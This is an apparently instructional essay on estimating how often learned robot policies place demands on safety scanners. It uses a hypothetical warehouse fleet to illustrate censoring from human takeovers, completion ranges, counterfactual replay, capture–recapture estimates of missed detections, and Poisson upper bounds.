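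To compare methods, an experimenter can fix the mix of situations in advance. Ankile and colleagues measure success in separate episodes without human help, and test every method from the same set of starting positions. A warehouse operator probably couldn't do this with staff, but could do something similar with dummies on a test course.

### Episodes that end too soon

A censored episode is a stretch of operation that ended before anyone could see whether a demand would arise. The term "censored" comes from medical statistics, where a patient may leave a trial before the researchers learn how long the patient survives. Episodes in a robot fleet can end early, or stop being observed, in several ways.

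In the simplest case, the log ends before a demand could be seen. If a robot is halfway down an aisle when the month's recording stops, we can't tell from the log whether it would have met someone at the end of the aisle.

Replacing the policy has the same effect. The last interval under version A ends when the next version takes over, and anything that happens afterwards counts towards the next version. The operator's reason for the change matters. A replacement on a date fixed months ahead is unrelated to what the robots were doing that day. But if the operator withdrew the policy because supervisors had noticed the robots passing people more and more closely, the record stops just as demands were becoming likely.

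When a log buffer fills up, new entries overwrite the oldest ones. Suppose that a scanner's memory holds 50 entries, that a technician reads it once a month, and that one robot made 80 stops in 500 motion hours that month. The 30 oldest entries are gone, so dividing the remaining 50 by 500 gives 0.10 stops per hour, when the real rate was 0.16. Robots with the most stops lose the most entries, so the error is largest for them. The operator can avoid most of this error by counting only the motion hours since the oldest surviving entry. If those come to 310, the estimate is 49 divided by 310, or about 0.16. The count excludes the oldest entry because it marks the start of the window.

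Some systems keep only daily totals. Dividing a day's total by that day's hours still gives the average rate of stops, but the operator can no longer merge re-triggers, match a stop to a camera frame or separate the quiet shift from the crowded one. If a technician changed the scanner settings at noon, the operator can't divide that day's stops between the old settings and the new. For the invented fleet, the operator would know there were 1,240 stops but couldn't derive the 60 from the totals alone.

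An operator who sees a robot approaching a worker may also take the controls or press the emergency stop, ending the approach. Without that intervention, the scanner might have had to act a second later, or the policy might have braked by itself.

Speed reductions are harder to classify. The invented fleet's warning fields slow a robot down, and often the object then never reaches the protective field. If the rate describes how often the deployed robot places demands on its scanner, the slowdown cut nothing off, because it is part of the robot and no demand arose. If the rate describes how often the policy would cause demands at another site, where the robots have no warning fields, each slowdown cut off an approach whose outcome nobody saw. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that a supervised system and the policy inside it "are not the same object". The operator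 should decide which of the two the rate describes, and should not apply a rate measured with slowdowns to a site without them.

### When the cut comes because a demand was near

Censoring is harmless when the time of the cut is unrelated to how close a demand was, as with a cut at the end of the month. The right treatment is then to keep the hours up to the cut and count no demand in them.

Dropping unfinished stretches makes the estimated rate too high. In the invented fleet, each robot covers 500 motion hours in the month and causes three policy demands on average. At the end of the month, it has typically gone about 160 hours since its last demand. Dropping those hours for all 20 robots would remove more than 3,000 of the 10,000 hours but none of the demands, so the estimate would rise from 6.0 to nearly 9 per 1,000 hours.

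Censoring is informative when observation stops because a demand was near, and operator takeovers are the main example. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips from public roads of drivers taking over from a driver-assistance system, which controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. They fitted a model of ordinary human braking to the way drivers braked after taking over. They then applied the model to approaches on which the system was still driving, including some that ended without a takeover. They compared the car's actual closing speed on the vehicle ahead, relative to the remaining distance, with what that ratio would have been after one second of human driving.

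Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing faster than the model, so they were not spread randomly over the driving time. For each 0.01 per second of excess, the odds of the system being switched off in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. Adding this measure to a statistical model only slightly improved the ranking of moments by takeover risk, so drivers evidently had other reasons for taking over too.

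Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds after the takeover rather than the five seconds before. A record that stopped at the takeover would have missed the most dangerous moment in those cases.

They also found that in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to act before the system disengaged. A robot's log may likewise record the change to manual mode shortly after the supervisor first touches the controls. The time at risk should end at the first human input, because after that the policy no longer controls the motion alone.

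Some robot-learning systems create informative censoring by design, because they interrupt the attempts that seem likely to fail. Yu and colleagues' detector, which calls for a person when the robot seems to be failing, had an average accuracy of nearly 95% over four tasks. Accuracy here is the mean of the share of failed attempts in which the detector raised a warning and the share of successful attempts in which it did not. If both shares were 95% and 300 of 1,000 attempts would fail without intervention, the detector would interrupt 285 of those 300 and 35 of the 700 that would succeed. Of the 680 attempts left, 15 would fail, a failure rate of about 2% instead of 30%. Dropping the interrupted attempts as incomplete would therefore understate the failure rate by a factor of more than ten, and a more accurate detector would make the error larger.

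The same bias affects the invented fleet. During the month, supervisors took control of a moving robot 25 times before any object reached the robot's protective field. If 20 of these approaches would have become policy demands, the true rate is 8.0 per 1,000 hours. Leaving out the takeovers gives 6.0, a quarter too low.

Standard methods for censored data do not remove this bias. The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to estimate how long something takes when some cases drop out of observation, assumes that the cases lost at a given time would have continued like those still observed. Wang and Zhou used it to estimate how soon a dangerous approach resolved after a takeover. They saw 1,021 of the 2,031 approaches resolve. Another 204 reached the five-second limit, which does not bias the estimate because the limit was fixed in advance, and 34 ended when the driver switched the system back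 on.

The remaining 772 ended when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the record. That vehicle may have turned off, ending the danger, or the sensor may have lost track of it while the danger continued. Wang and Zhou's estimate treats both cases alike. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail here and that their uncertainty ranges do not cover the resulting error. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis on the 994 approaches with the same vehicle in view throughout, but they point out that restricting the analysis to fully tracked approaches is itself a form of selection.

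### The completion range

If nobody knows how the interrupted episodes would have ended, an analyst can still work out the lowest and highest values that the data allow. Yang and colleagues call this the completion range. The analyst first fixes what counts as an adverse outcome: something that either happens or doesn't within an episode of set length, for a named configuration, with no protective intervention. Of n episodes, k had a known adverse outcome and m ended unresolved after an intervention. (This m is a count of episodes and has nothing to do with the activation rate m above.) All the others must be known to have ended well. The share of adverse outcomes then lies somewhere in the range

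k/n to (k + m)/n

The lower end of the range assumes that every interrupted episode would have ended well, and the upper end assumes that every one would have ended badly. In one example, 500 episodes include no known adverse outcomes and 12 unresolved ones, so the range is 0 to 0.024. Leaving out the 12 would make the rate look like zero (0 out of 488).

For the thousand attempts under the failure detector, the method puts the failure rate between 1.5% and 33.5%. This range contains the assumed true rate of 30%, whereas the 2% estimate from the uninterrupted attempts is far too low. The range is wide because the detector interrupted 320 attempts, and no calculation can determine whether they would have failed.

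*AgentFaultBench* (2026), a benchmark for how software agents recover when their tools fail, also reports successes twice, counting unknown outcomes first as failures and then as successes. It leaves a run as unknown when the test infrastructure broke down, even if part of the final state is still readable. An operator might adopt the same rule for takeovers, because a reviewer may easily be tempted to guess what would have happened next from the last frames recorded before the takeover.

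For the invented fleet, the 25 takeovers give a range of 60 to 85 policy demands in 10,000 motion hours, or 6.0 to 8.5 per 1,000. Converting a share of episodes to a rate per hour also assumes that each takeover hid at most one demand. This is reasonable if an episode is a single approach, since the counting rule merges repeated stops for the same object, but not if the supervisor kept control for an hour and the analyst left that hour in the denominator. The analyst has to subtract the hours under human control from the motion hours.

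The range covers the outcomes that nobody saw in this particular month. It does not allow for chance, which would require a confidence bound on the count, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading it as a confidence interval. If the fleet ran for 100,000 hours with demands and takeovers at the same rates, there would be 600 demands and 250 takeovers. A confidence interval would become much narrower, but the range would still be 6.0 to 8.5.

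The only ways to narrow the range are to have fewer takeovers or to find out how some of them would have ended. Having fewer takeovers is a poor goal. A nervous supervisor who stepped in 300 times would raise the top of the range to 36 per 1,000 hours, which might tempt a manager to tell staff to hold back. The scanner would stop some of the approaches they then let run, as it is meant to, but it can fail, and a supervisor who has been told to wait may wait too long.

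### Replaying what would have happened

A counterfactual replay simulates the seconds after a takeover as if nobody had intervened, to estimate how the interrupted episode would have ended. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for Waymo's self-driving cars in Phoenix, Arizona. In 2019 the cars drove 6.1 million miles with a trained operator behind the wheel who could take over at any time.

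For each takeover, Schwall and colleagues gave the driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the takeover and simulated where it would have driven. They used the software version the car was running at the time, because newer versions had already been improved using lessons from these same events. They then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.

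An overlap did not necessarily mean there would have been a collision, since other people might have reacted to what the car did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind, which follows its recorded path at full speed, runs into it. A real driver would probably have braked, so in such cases the researchers replaced the recorded path with a model of how people try to avoid collisions.

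Replaying the takeovers in simulation produced 29 contacts, in addition to the 18 that really happened, one of which came from 65,000 miles without an operator. A report on real contacts alone would have left out more than half of the 47. The simulated contacts came from less than 0.1% of the takeovers, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers. Without replay, the completion range would have run from 18 contacts to over 29,000, which is too wide to be useful. Most of the takeovers had nothing to do with safety, which is why so few led to a contact.

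Some takeovers in a warehouse can be classified without a simulator. Suppose a robot is driving at 1.2 metres per second down an aisle too narrow to turn in, and a worker is standing two metres ahead with their back to it when the supervisor takes over. The protective field extends 1.5 metres ahead, so the robot has half a metre left before the field reaches the worker, but braking at one metre per second squared, it needs 0.72 metres to stop. The field would have reached the worker whatever the policy did next, so the takeover counts as a policy demand if the worker would have stayed put.

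If the worker had been four metres away, the policy would have had about a second and a half to start braking, and only a replay can show whether it would have done so. The replay may settle the case if the log contains everything the policy received up to the takeover, the same policy version runs in the simulator, and the outcome is clear within a second or two. The outcome also must not depend on a guess about what the worker would have done. Repeating the replay with the worker standing still, walking on and stepping back is one way to check this. If the field reaches the worker every time, the takeover was a demand. If it never does, there was no demand, and if the results differ, the case stays unresolved. For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues used models that give a single response to each situation, and they acknowledge that the assumed reaction time can determine whether a simulated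 contact occurs.

Knowing why a person took over does not show what would have happened otherwise. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving self-driving policies, includes an automatic way to sort takeovers by cause. It predicts 1,000 possible next positions for each nearby object and checks whether the object did something unexpected. It correctly recognised 2,221 of 2,400 video frames (92.5%) from "casual" takeovers, which no object had brought about. Assuming that only objects within 20 metres could matter raised this to 99.7%. Such a tool could help a reviewer decide which takeovers to examine first, but a supervisor may take over casually a moment before the policy would have driven at someone. Yang and colleagues make the more general point that calling an intervention precautionary does not establish that the episode would have ended safely.

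The more serious objection to replay is that the simulator must be validated for close approaches. Schwall and colleagues call their results "informative, but not definitive" and expect that better models of human behaviour may change some of them. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) likewise describes understanding correctly how people would have reacted as critical to judging whether a simulated collision would really have happened. Waymo uses closed-course tests to check that hard braking in simulation matches that of the real car, and it does not consider simulation alone enough to decide that a car is ready.

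Human reactions are much harder to check than brakes, because supervisors interrupt the close approaches that would show how people behave in the last two metres. A learned policy adds another difficulty, because the recorded camera images match only the path the robot took. Once the simulated robot leaves that path, the simulator has to generate new images, and the policy may respond to flaws in them.

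The operator of the invented fleet could test the simulator on the 60 policy demands, whose outcomes are known because nobody intervened before the scanner acted. The operator could start a replay two seconds before each stop and check whether the simulator predicts that the object enters the field, then do the same for close approaches that ended without a stop. If the simulator missed 6 of the 60, it would class about one real demand in ten as harmless, and the operator could not safely remove a takeover from the range based on the simulator's prediction alone. Even a good score would leave some doubt, because supervisors tend to step in when a robot does something odd, and the simulator may be less accurate in those cases than in ordinary ones.

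If the simulator passed, and replay classified 7 of the 25 takeovers as demands and 10 as harmless, 8 would remain unresolved. The range would then narrow to between 6.7 and 7.5 per 1,000 hours. The invented fleet has no such simulator, so its range stays at 6.0 to 8.5.

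## Demands the safety function missed

When a supervisor takes over, the log at least records that something happened, but an unrevealed demand leaves no entry. The operator therefore has to estimate q, the share of demands missing from the log, from another record.

### How demands go missing

A demand can be missing from the log because the scanner had failed, because it was working but couldn't sense the object, or because it stopped the robot but the entry was lost. In the last case the safety function worked, so the demand is not strictly unrevealed, but the lost entry lowers the count just as much.

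Failed hardware is probably the rarest cause of missed demands. At a PFH of one in a million per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2, the expected number of dangerous failures in 10,000 hours of operation is 0.01, so there is about a 1% chance that any of the 20 scanners failed dangerously during the month.

An unnoticed failure hides every later demand on that robot until someone finds it. Each robot in the invented fleet causes about 35 policy demands a year, so a scanner that failed halfway through a year without tests would hide 17 or 18 of them. But the fleet would have such a failure only about once in nine years. With one test a year, failures would hide about 0.3% of all demands on average, which is the PFD for that test interval. The invented fleet tests each scanner three times a month, so failures should hide a far smaller share of its demands.

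Objects that a working scanner can't sense probably account for more missed demands. According to MiR's *Obstacle detection*, a page from a mobile robot's manual, the robot's scanners sit 200 millimetres above the floor and detect only what crosses the plane at that height, so they miss overhangs above it and pallets below it. They also detect glass poorly. Raising the scanners to catch overhanging loads could make them miss a person lying on the floor, which is why a scanner manual on ManualsHive sets the maximum height at 200 millimetres.

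Other detection gaps depend on distance and settings. SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), another scanner manual, warns that detection is restricted in the 50 millimetres in front of the optics cover. The Robot Report notes that a person may pass through a vertical protective field undetected if a technician sets multiple sampling too high. PFH does not include these missed detections, because the scanner is working as built.

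Whether an object above the scan plane counts as a missed demand depends on the written condition for a demand. In the invented fleet, the condition is any object inside the protective field, but the field is drawn on a floor plan and has no height. If the operator takes the field to be the scan plane alone, the count leaves out dangers such as a forklift's raised forks. To measure what the scanner misses, the operator should define the field as extending up to the height of the robot and its load. The 60 logged policy demands stay the same, since an object crossed the scan plane in each of them.

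Approaches made while a field is muted don't count as missed, because the muted hours are outside the time at risk. If nobody recorded the muting, those hours are still included in the time at risk, so the approaches do count.

### Why the log can't supply the missed share

The logged rate and the true rate are related by

observed rate = true rate × (1 − q)

If demands arrive independently at a steady rate, and the scanner misses each one with the same probability, the logged demands also arrive independently, at a lower steady rate. Statisticians call this thinning. The number and timing of the logged demands therefore can't show how many the scanner missed. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes the difficulty as distinguishing many events with a low reporting rate from few events with a high reporting rate.

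The 60 policy demands logged for the invented fleet could be all that occurred, or the safety function could have missed 10% of about 67 demands, or half of 120. A longer log wouldn't show which is true, because 600 logged demands in 100,000 hours would fit the same three miss rates.

Software for fitting statistical models may still return an answer when an analyst estimates both a total and a missed share from a single count. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) examined this case in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. The best fit is always the one in which nothing was missed, however poor the detection was. An analyst who didn't know this might take the result as evidence of a perfect scanner.

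Dividing by 1 − q corrects the average rate if q is known from elsewhere, but it does not correct every statistic calculated from the log. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) gives a simulated example with 200 counts, each partly dependent on the one before, in which only 40% of events were recorded. Dividing the recorded counts by 0.4 did not restore the dependence between successive counts, and it left more scatter than the original model had. In a warehouse this would matter if one demand made another more likely, for instance when a stopped robot blocks an aisle and people crowd round it. The corrected figure also has the statistical uncertainty of the 60 demands the operator counted, not of the 67 calculated.

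### Other records of the same approaches

A second detector can reveal some of what the scanner missed. MiR's robots also have 3D cameras, which cover heights up to 1.8 metres at a distance of 1.2 metres, so they could detect an overhanging load. MiR tells users not to rely on these cameras to detect people and not to treat them as protection in the risk assessment. Using them only to count missed demands is compatible with that warning, because the scanner still provides the protection.

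However, the cameras face only forward. If the policy also steers by them, they omit people the policy failed to detect, which is the same weakness they have when used to count encounters. Ceiling cameras in the warehouse would avoid this problem.

A person can also review recorded video, applying the same counting rule as for the log, but this is slow. Even at ten times normal speed, watching the invented fleet's 10,000 motion hours would take 1,000 hours.

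Staged tests measure the miss rate for a known object. For example, the German safety guide *Exceptional features in the design of conveyors using laser scanners* describes a tube 200 millimetres in diameter that stands in for a person lying down. But such tests don't measure how often robots meet the object. Suppose that in tests the scanner misses 1% of ordinary objects and every overhanging load. If 8% of demands involve overhanging loads, q is 0.92 × 0.01 + 0.08, or about 9%. Most of that comes from the 8%, which has to be estimated from video or some other record of the warehouse.

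Near-miss distances can help identify missed demands if a system other than the scanner measures them. If a robot with a 1.5-metre field came within 0.9 metres of a worker straight ahead and no stop followed, the scanner probably missed a demand. At 1.4 metres, a 20-centimetre measurement error could mean the worker was never inside the field.

Injury and damage reports reveal only the missed demands that ended in contact. If the scanner misses about seven policy demands a month and one in fifty ends in contact, the operator will see a report roughly every seven months. Several months without a report are therefore weak evidence that the scanner misses no demands.

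Repeated encounters with one object can also be used to estimate the miss rate. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), a study of residents' reports of problems to their city, uses the first report to establish that an incident exists and the later ones to estimate the reporting rate. A warehouse operator could do something similar when a ladder stays in an aisle all day. If the first robot stops for it and the scanners of eight of the next nine robots also respond, the miss rate for that ladder is about one in nine. This method leaves out the worst cases, because an object that no scanner can sense never causes a first stop.

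### Comparing the log with a camera review

The operator can use two records of the same month to estimate how many demands appear in neither record. Ecologists developed the method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half the second batch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half the population.

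Suppose reviewers watch ceiling-camera video of the invented fleet's whole month and find 50 policy demands. Of these, 45 match entries in the 60-entry safety log.

| | In the camera review | Not in the camera review |
|---|---|---|
| In the safety log | 45 | 15 |
| Not in the safety log | 5 | unknown |

The log contains 45 of the 50 demands that the reviewers found, or 90%. If it contains the same share of all demands, the total is 60 / 0.9, or about 66.7. The Chapman estimate adds one to each count to reduce the bias in small samples:

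(61 × 51 / 46) − 1 = 66.6

The total of 66.6 is 6.6 more than the log contains, so the safety function missed about 10% of the policy demands. Dividing 66.6 by 10,000 hours gives a true rate of about 6.7 per 1,000 hours, before allowing for the unresolved takeovers. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses the same calculation to estimate what share of infections a reporting system catches.

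The reviewers saw five of the missing demands, and only about 1.6 more are inferred. The operator should watch those five again to see whether the robot stopped. If it did, the scanner worked and the log is missing an entry. In the invented review, the robot kept driving all five times, so the scanner missed all five demands.

*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula for the Chapman estimate. For these counts the standard deviation is about 1.5, so the usual 95% interval would run from 63.6 to 69.6. The lower end is impossible because the two records together already contain 65 demands. Doerfler and colleagues prefer a different interval for this estimator. The interval describes only this month's total. The scanner's long-run miss rate is much less certain, since 5 misses in 50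 are compatible with a rate from about 3% to 22%.

Matching errors can easily change the result. If the camera and robot clocks drift apart and three true matches fail to link, the number of matches falls from 45 to 42, the estimated total rises to 71.3, and the missed share rises to 16%. Mistaken sightings also raise the missed share. If two of the five demands that only the reviewers found were actually robots passing just outside the field, the correct missed share would be about 6%.

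A missed share of 10% is also far above the scanner's certified PFD, which for SIL 2 is at most 1%. Both figures can be correct, because PFD covers only misses caused by a failed scanner, and most of these misses probably occur while the scanner is working. But an operator who calculated the hazard rate from the certified figure alone would leave out most of the missed demands.

### Cases that both sources miss

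The estimate of 66.6 assumes that the reviewers' chance of finding a demand doesn't depend on whether the scanner caught it. If ten more policy demands had involved glass doors that neither the scanner nor the reviewers could see, the three counts would still be 45, 15 and 5 and the estimate still 66.6, but the true total would be 76.6 and the scanner would have missed 22% of the demands.

An analyst can't tell from the counts whether this has happened. Two lists give only three counts, so the analyst can't also fit a term for dependence between the lists, as *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) explains. The analyst can instead assume different degrees of dependence and see how much the estimate changes. In the table below, an odds ratio of 5 means that the odds of the reviewers finding a demand were five times as high for demands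 the scanner caught as for demands it missed.

| Assumed odds ratio | Missed by both | Total | Share missed by the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 65.8 | 9% |
| 1 (independent) | 1.7 | 66.7 | 10% |
| 5 | 8.3 | 73.3 | 18% |
| 10 | 16.7 | 81.7 | 27% |

Every row of the table fits the observed counts perfectly. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that no one should publish an estimate unless they can justify the assumption behind it from knowledge of how the data arose. An operator might reasonably report the whole table anyway, because even a rough range is better than treating q as zero.

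Dependence can come from the way people work. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a paper on deaths at work in Norway, gives the example of a death known to police and labour inspectors, which the examining doctor probably also hears about and records as work-related. In the warehouse, a reviewer might save time by jumping to the time stamps in the safety log. That reviewer will find nearly everything the scanner caught and little else, so the scanner will appear to miss almost nothing.

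Correlated errors can also come from the detectors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested whether pairs of image-recognition networks made mistakes on the same images. Their errors had a correlation of nearly 0.6 even when the networks had different training data, designs and starting weights. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the networks less accurate. Using different sensors helped more, though not enough to make the errors independent.

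If two detectors each missed 10% of demands independently, both would miss the same demand 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, that would rise to 6.4%, and a two-source estimate would put each detector's miss rate at 4% instead of 10%. A laser scanner and a ceiling camera should be less alike than the image classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues tested on small academic data sets. Still, MiR lists transparent and reflective objects as a weakness of both its scanners and its 3D cameras.

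Dependence in the other direction makes the estimate too high. *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) discusses children seriously injured in road accidents in Northumbria, England, between 1990 and 1995. Very few cases appeared in both police and hospital records, and assuming independence greatly overestimated the total. Something similar could happen in a warehouse, because reviewers watching video are more likely to notice a robot that brushes past a worker than one that stops 1.5 metres away. In the extreme case, the reviewers would have found every demand the scanner missed, and the scanner would have missed 5 out of 65 demands, or 8%.

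A third source can be used to check whether the first two are dependent. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared three lists of breast cancer cases: a tissue registry, a screening programme and cases discussed at medical team meetings. The pairs that included the registry gave estimated totals of 766 and 814, but screening and meetings together gave 958. A test using the registry gave an odds ratio of 0.52 for those two lists, meaning that cases on one were less likely to be on the other. Merging them gave an estimate of 803. For the invented fleet, the third source could be distance tags that workers wear, though these would not reveal demands missing from all three records.

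Dividing the demands into groups also helps, because the two sources then need to be independent only within each group. Suppose that in open aisles the log has 50 demands, the review has 44, and 42 match, while in the area with overhanging loads the log has 10, the review has 6, and 3 match. The Chapman estimates are 52.4 and 18.3, which add up to 70.6 before rounding. The estimated missed share rises from 10% without grouping to 15%, because both the scanner and the reviewers did worse near the overhanging loads. But the estimate for that area rests on three matches, so it is very uncertain.

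The better remedy is to choose at random which hours to review. Doerfler and colleagues call such a random sample an anchor stream. In their example, one stream is a set of reported cancer recurrences, and the other is a random sample of 200 patients whose medical records trained staff checked. Because chance alone decides who enters the sample, it can't depend on who was reported. For a fleet the estimate is

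total = logged demands + (unlogged demands found / share of hours reviewed)

If the operator reviewed a random tenth of the hours and found one unlogged demand, the estimate would be 60 + 1 / 0.1, or 70, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Reviewing half the hours and finding three would take longer but give a more precise estimate of 66, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The method assumes that the reviewers recognise every demand in the hours they watch, so random sampling doesn't solve the problem of the glass doors.

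### Real demands as tests of the scanner

Each time a scanner stops a robot for a real object, it also passes a test. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?*, worked out how far an operator can rely on such stops as tests. They considered oil drilling, where a blowout preventer's pipe ram holds the drill pipe during routine work and also has to close the well in an emergency. The routine uses are also demands, and they can reveal a fault before an emergency.

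If a demand reveals every kind of failure and staff repair the fault at once, then for a function without redundancy

PFD ≈ dangerous failure rate × mean time between demands

The invented fleet's scanners have 480 demands in 10,000 hours, or about one every 21 hours. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be about 0.00002, compared with 0.003 for a single test each year. Testing at regular 21-hour intervals would halve the PFD from 0.00002 to 0.00001. Demands come at random, so a failure is more likely to occur during one of the longer gaps between them.

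Multiplying this PFD by the demand rate gives the failure rate, however frequent the demands are, so the overestimate in the flare valve example disappears. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) also derives a PFD that depends on the demand rate in this way, and argues for using it in both low and high demand.

The formula relies on somebody noticing when the function fails to respond, which is doubtful if the robot passes the worker without contact. An activation log contains only the demands that the scanner responded to, so a success rate calculated from it is 100% for any scanner.

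A long gap between a safety function's responses can be a sign that it has failed. Jin and colleagues propose a maximum gap, after which staff test the function. If the invented fleet's limit were 48 motion hours, about one gap in ten would exceed it by chance, adding a couple of tests per robot each month, but staff would discover any failed scanner within a few working days.

Even a successful response leaves parts of the safety function untested. When a ram closes and holds a drill pipe, that doesn't show whether the ram leaks. Stopping for a shelf upright straight ahead doesn't show that the scanner would detect dark trousers at the left edge of its field, or that it switches to the correct field at another speed. Redundant parts can also hide failures. If any two of three gas detectors can raise an alarm, an alarm doesn't reveal whether the third works. Jin and colleagues therefore require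 a thorough inspection after every demand. That seems impractical for a robot that stops every few hours, so automatic checks of each channel would have to replace it.

Dangerous failures that demands do not reveal can account for most of the PFD. Suppose demands reveal 80% of the scanner's dangerous failures and only a full annual test reveals the rest. The 80% contributes less than 0.00002 to the PFD, while the remaining 20% contributes about 0.0006, more than thirty times as much, so frequent demands do not justify cancelling the annual test.

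Jin and colleagues also limit the credit to non-critical demands, where a failure to respond does little harm, and advise caution about spurious activations. A stop caused by dust shows that the scanner can still halt the robot, but if such stops counted as tests, a scanner with a dirty cover would appear more reliable than a clean one.

### A detector with a bounded miss rate

An engineer can build a detector whose miss rate has a limit from the start, instead of estimating the miss rate afterwards. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) does this for small drones. A person watches a controller fly the drone and stops each flight that becomes unsafe. The system stores the drone's state at that moment as an error state, and later raises an alarm whenever the drone comes close enough to any stored error state.

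To set the threshold for "close enough", the system measures the distance from each stored error state to its nearest neighbour and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. For N error states and a permitted miss rate ε, the threshold is the distance at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 25 error states and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the threshold is the 21st smallest distance. The reasoning is that a new error state from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the 26, so it should fall within the threshold at least 80% of the time. The permitted miss rate can't be lower than 1 / (N + 1), or about 4% here, and lowering it generally means more false alarms.

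In one test, the drone used camera images to steer through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 of them. Across 20 random splits of these flights into building and testing data, the average miss rate stayed below the limit.

Such a detector could serve as the invented fleet's second source. If it missed at most 10% of real policy demands and flagged 60, the true number would be at most about 67, ignoring chance variation. But it has to learn from examples that people find by watching video, not only from the 60 demands in the safety log. The scanner caught those, so if the detector learned only from them, the 10% limit would apply only to demands of that kind, and both the scanner and the detector might miss raised forks.

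The guarantee also assumes that the person's judgement is correct and that the stored error states are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, under one fixed policy. It holds on average over all the data sets that might have been collected, so a particular detector may miss more than its limit. Feldman and colleagues also assume that the unsafe states stay the same over time, which makes a warehouse full of people much harder to handle than a room with fixed obstacles. They name moving surroundings as a next step.

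They tested what happens when the data lacks a type of failure. They set the limit on the miss rate at 5% and collected flights that started on one side of a room. They then flew the drone from the other side, where it hit different pillars. The miss rate rose sharply as flights from the other side became more common, but it stayed near 5% when a quarter of the stored examples came from that side. By their formula, if a fifth of the failures change from familiar types to new ones, the guaranteed limit for a detector with 25 examples rises from 5% to about 40%.

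Using the detector to change the controller can have the same effect. The original controller crashed in 52% of flights. When Feldman and colleagues made it avoid every state the detector would flag, it still crashed in 32%, mostly at the corners of obstacles, which the stored examples didn't cover. Leaving the controller unchanged and switching to a backup when the controller's plan entered a flagged region reduced crashes to 14%. Developers who trained a warehouse policy to avoid everything its detector flags would probably be left with the failures the detector misses, and could no longer rely on the 10% limit.

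## From a count to an upper bound, and the operating time it takes

The invented fleet's log records 60 policy demands in 10,000 motion hours, an estimated rate of 6.0 per 1,000 hours. If the same robots ran for another month under the same policy, the count would probably differ by chance. An upper bound allows for this variation by giving the highest demand rate that is reasonably consistent with the count, so it is a safer basis than the estimate for deciding how reliable a safety function has to be.

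### The constant-rate model

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson process. Demands arrive one at a time at a constant rate r, and the number in one stretch of time says nothing about the number in another. Over T hours at risk, the expected number is μ = rT, and the probability of exactly k demands is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

The standard deviation of the count is the square root of μ. If the fleet's expected count were 60 demands a month, the standard deviation would be 7.7, and the count would fall between 52 and 68 in about seven months out of ten.

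The counting rule helps the log to fit this model, because it merges repeated stops for the same object.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, make nearly the same assumptions about self-driving cars, with miles in place of hours. They concede that the failure rate may not be constant, but consider a constant rate an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. For a car whose software keeps changing, they suggest that simple safety subsystems may keep the overall failure rate low and steady while the learned part evolves. That argument doesn't apply to a policy demand rate, which measures what the learned part does before any safety function acts.

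### The exact upper bound

The upper bound is the highest true rate at which a count of 60 or fewer would still have at least a 5% probability. Such a count is quite ordinary when the expected number of activations is 60, but its probability drops as the expected number rises, reaching 5% at 74.4. Dividing 74.4 by 10,000 hours gives an upper bound of 7.4 activations per 1,000 hours.

A formula gives the same answer without trial and error. The log contains k demands or fewer exactly when demand number k + 1 has not yet arrived by hour T. The wait for that demand is the sum of k + 1 independent waits, each with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1/r. Multiplying this sum by 2r gives a quantity with a chi-squared distribution, which every statistics package includes, with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom. The probability of k demands or fewer is therefore the probability that a chi-squared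 variable exceeds 2rT. Setting it to 5% and solving for r gives

upper bound = χ²(0.95; 2(k + 1)) / (2T)

Here χ²(0.95; d) is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. For 60 demands, d is 122 and the percentile is 148.8. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.0074 per hour.

If the true rate were 7.4 per 1,000 hours or more, the probability of 60 or fewer demands in a month would be at most 5%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated use. An operator who calculated such a bound every month for many fleets would set it below the true rate no more than about one time in twenty.

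This does not mean that this fleet's rate has a 95% probability of being below 7.4. To assign a probability to the rate itself, the operator would have to specify how plausible different rates were before anyone opened the log. Zhao and colleagues stress how different these two kinds of confidence are, although people base decisions on both. The 95% also does not account for demands that analysts attributed wrongly or that the scanner missed.

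### Bounds for the invented fleet

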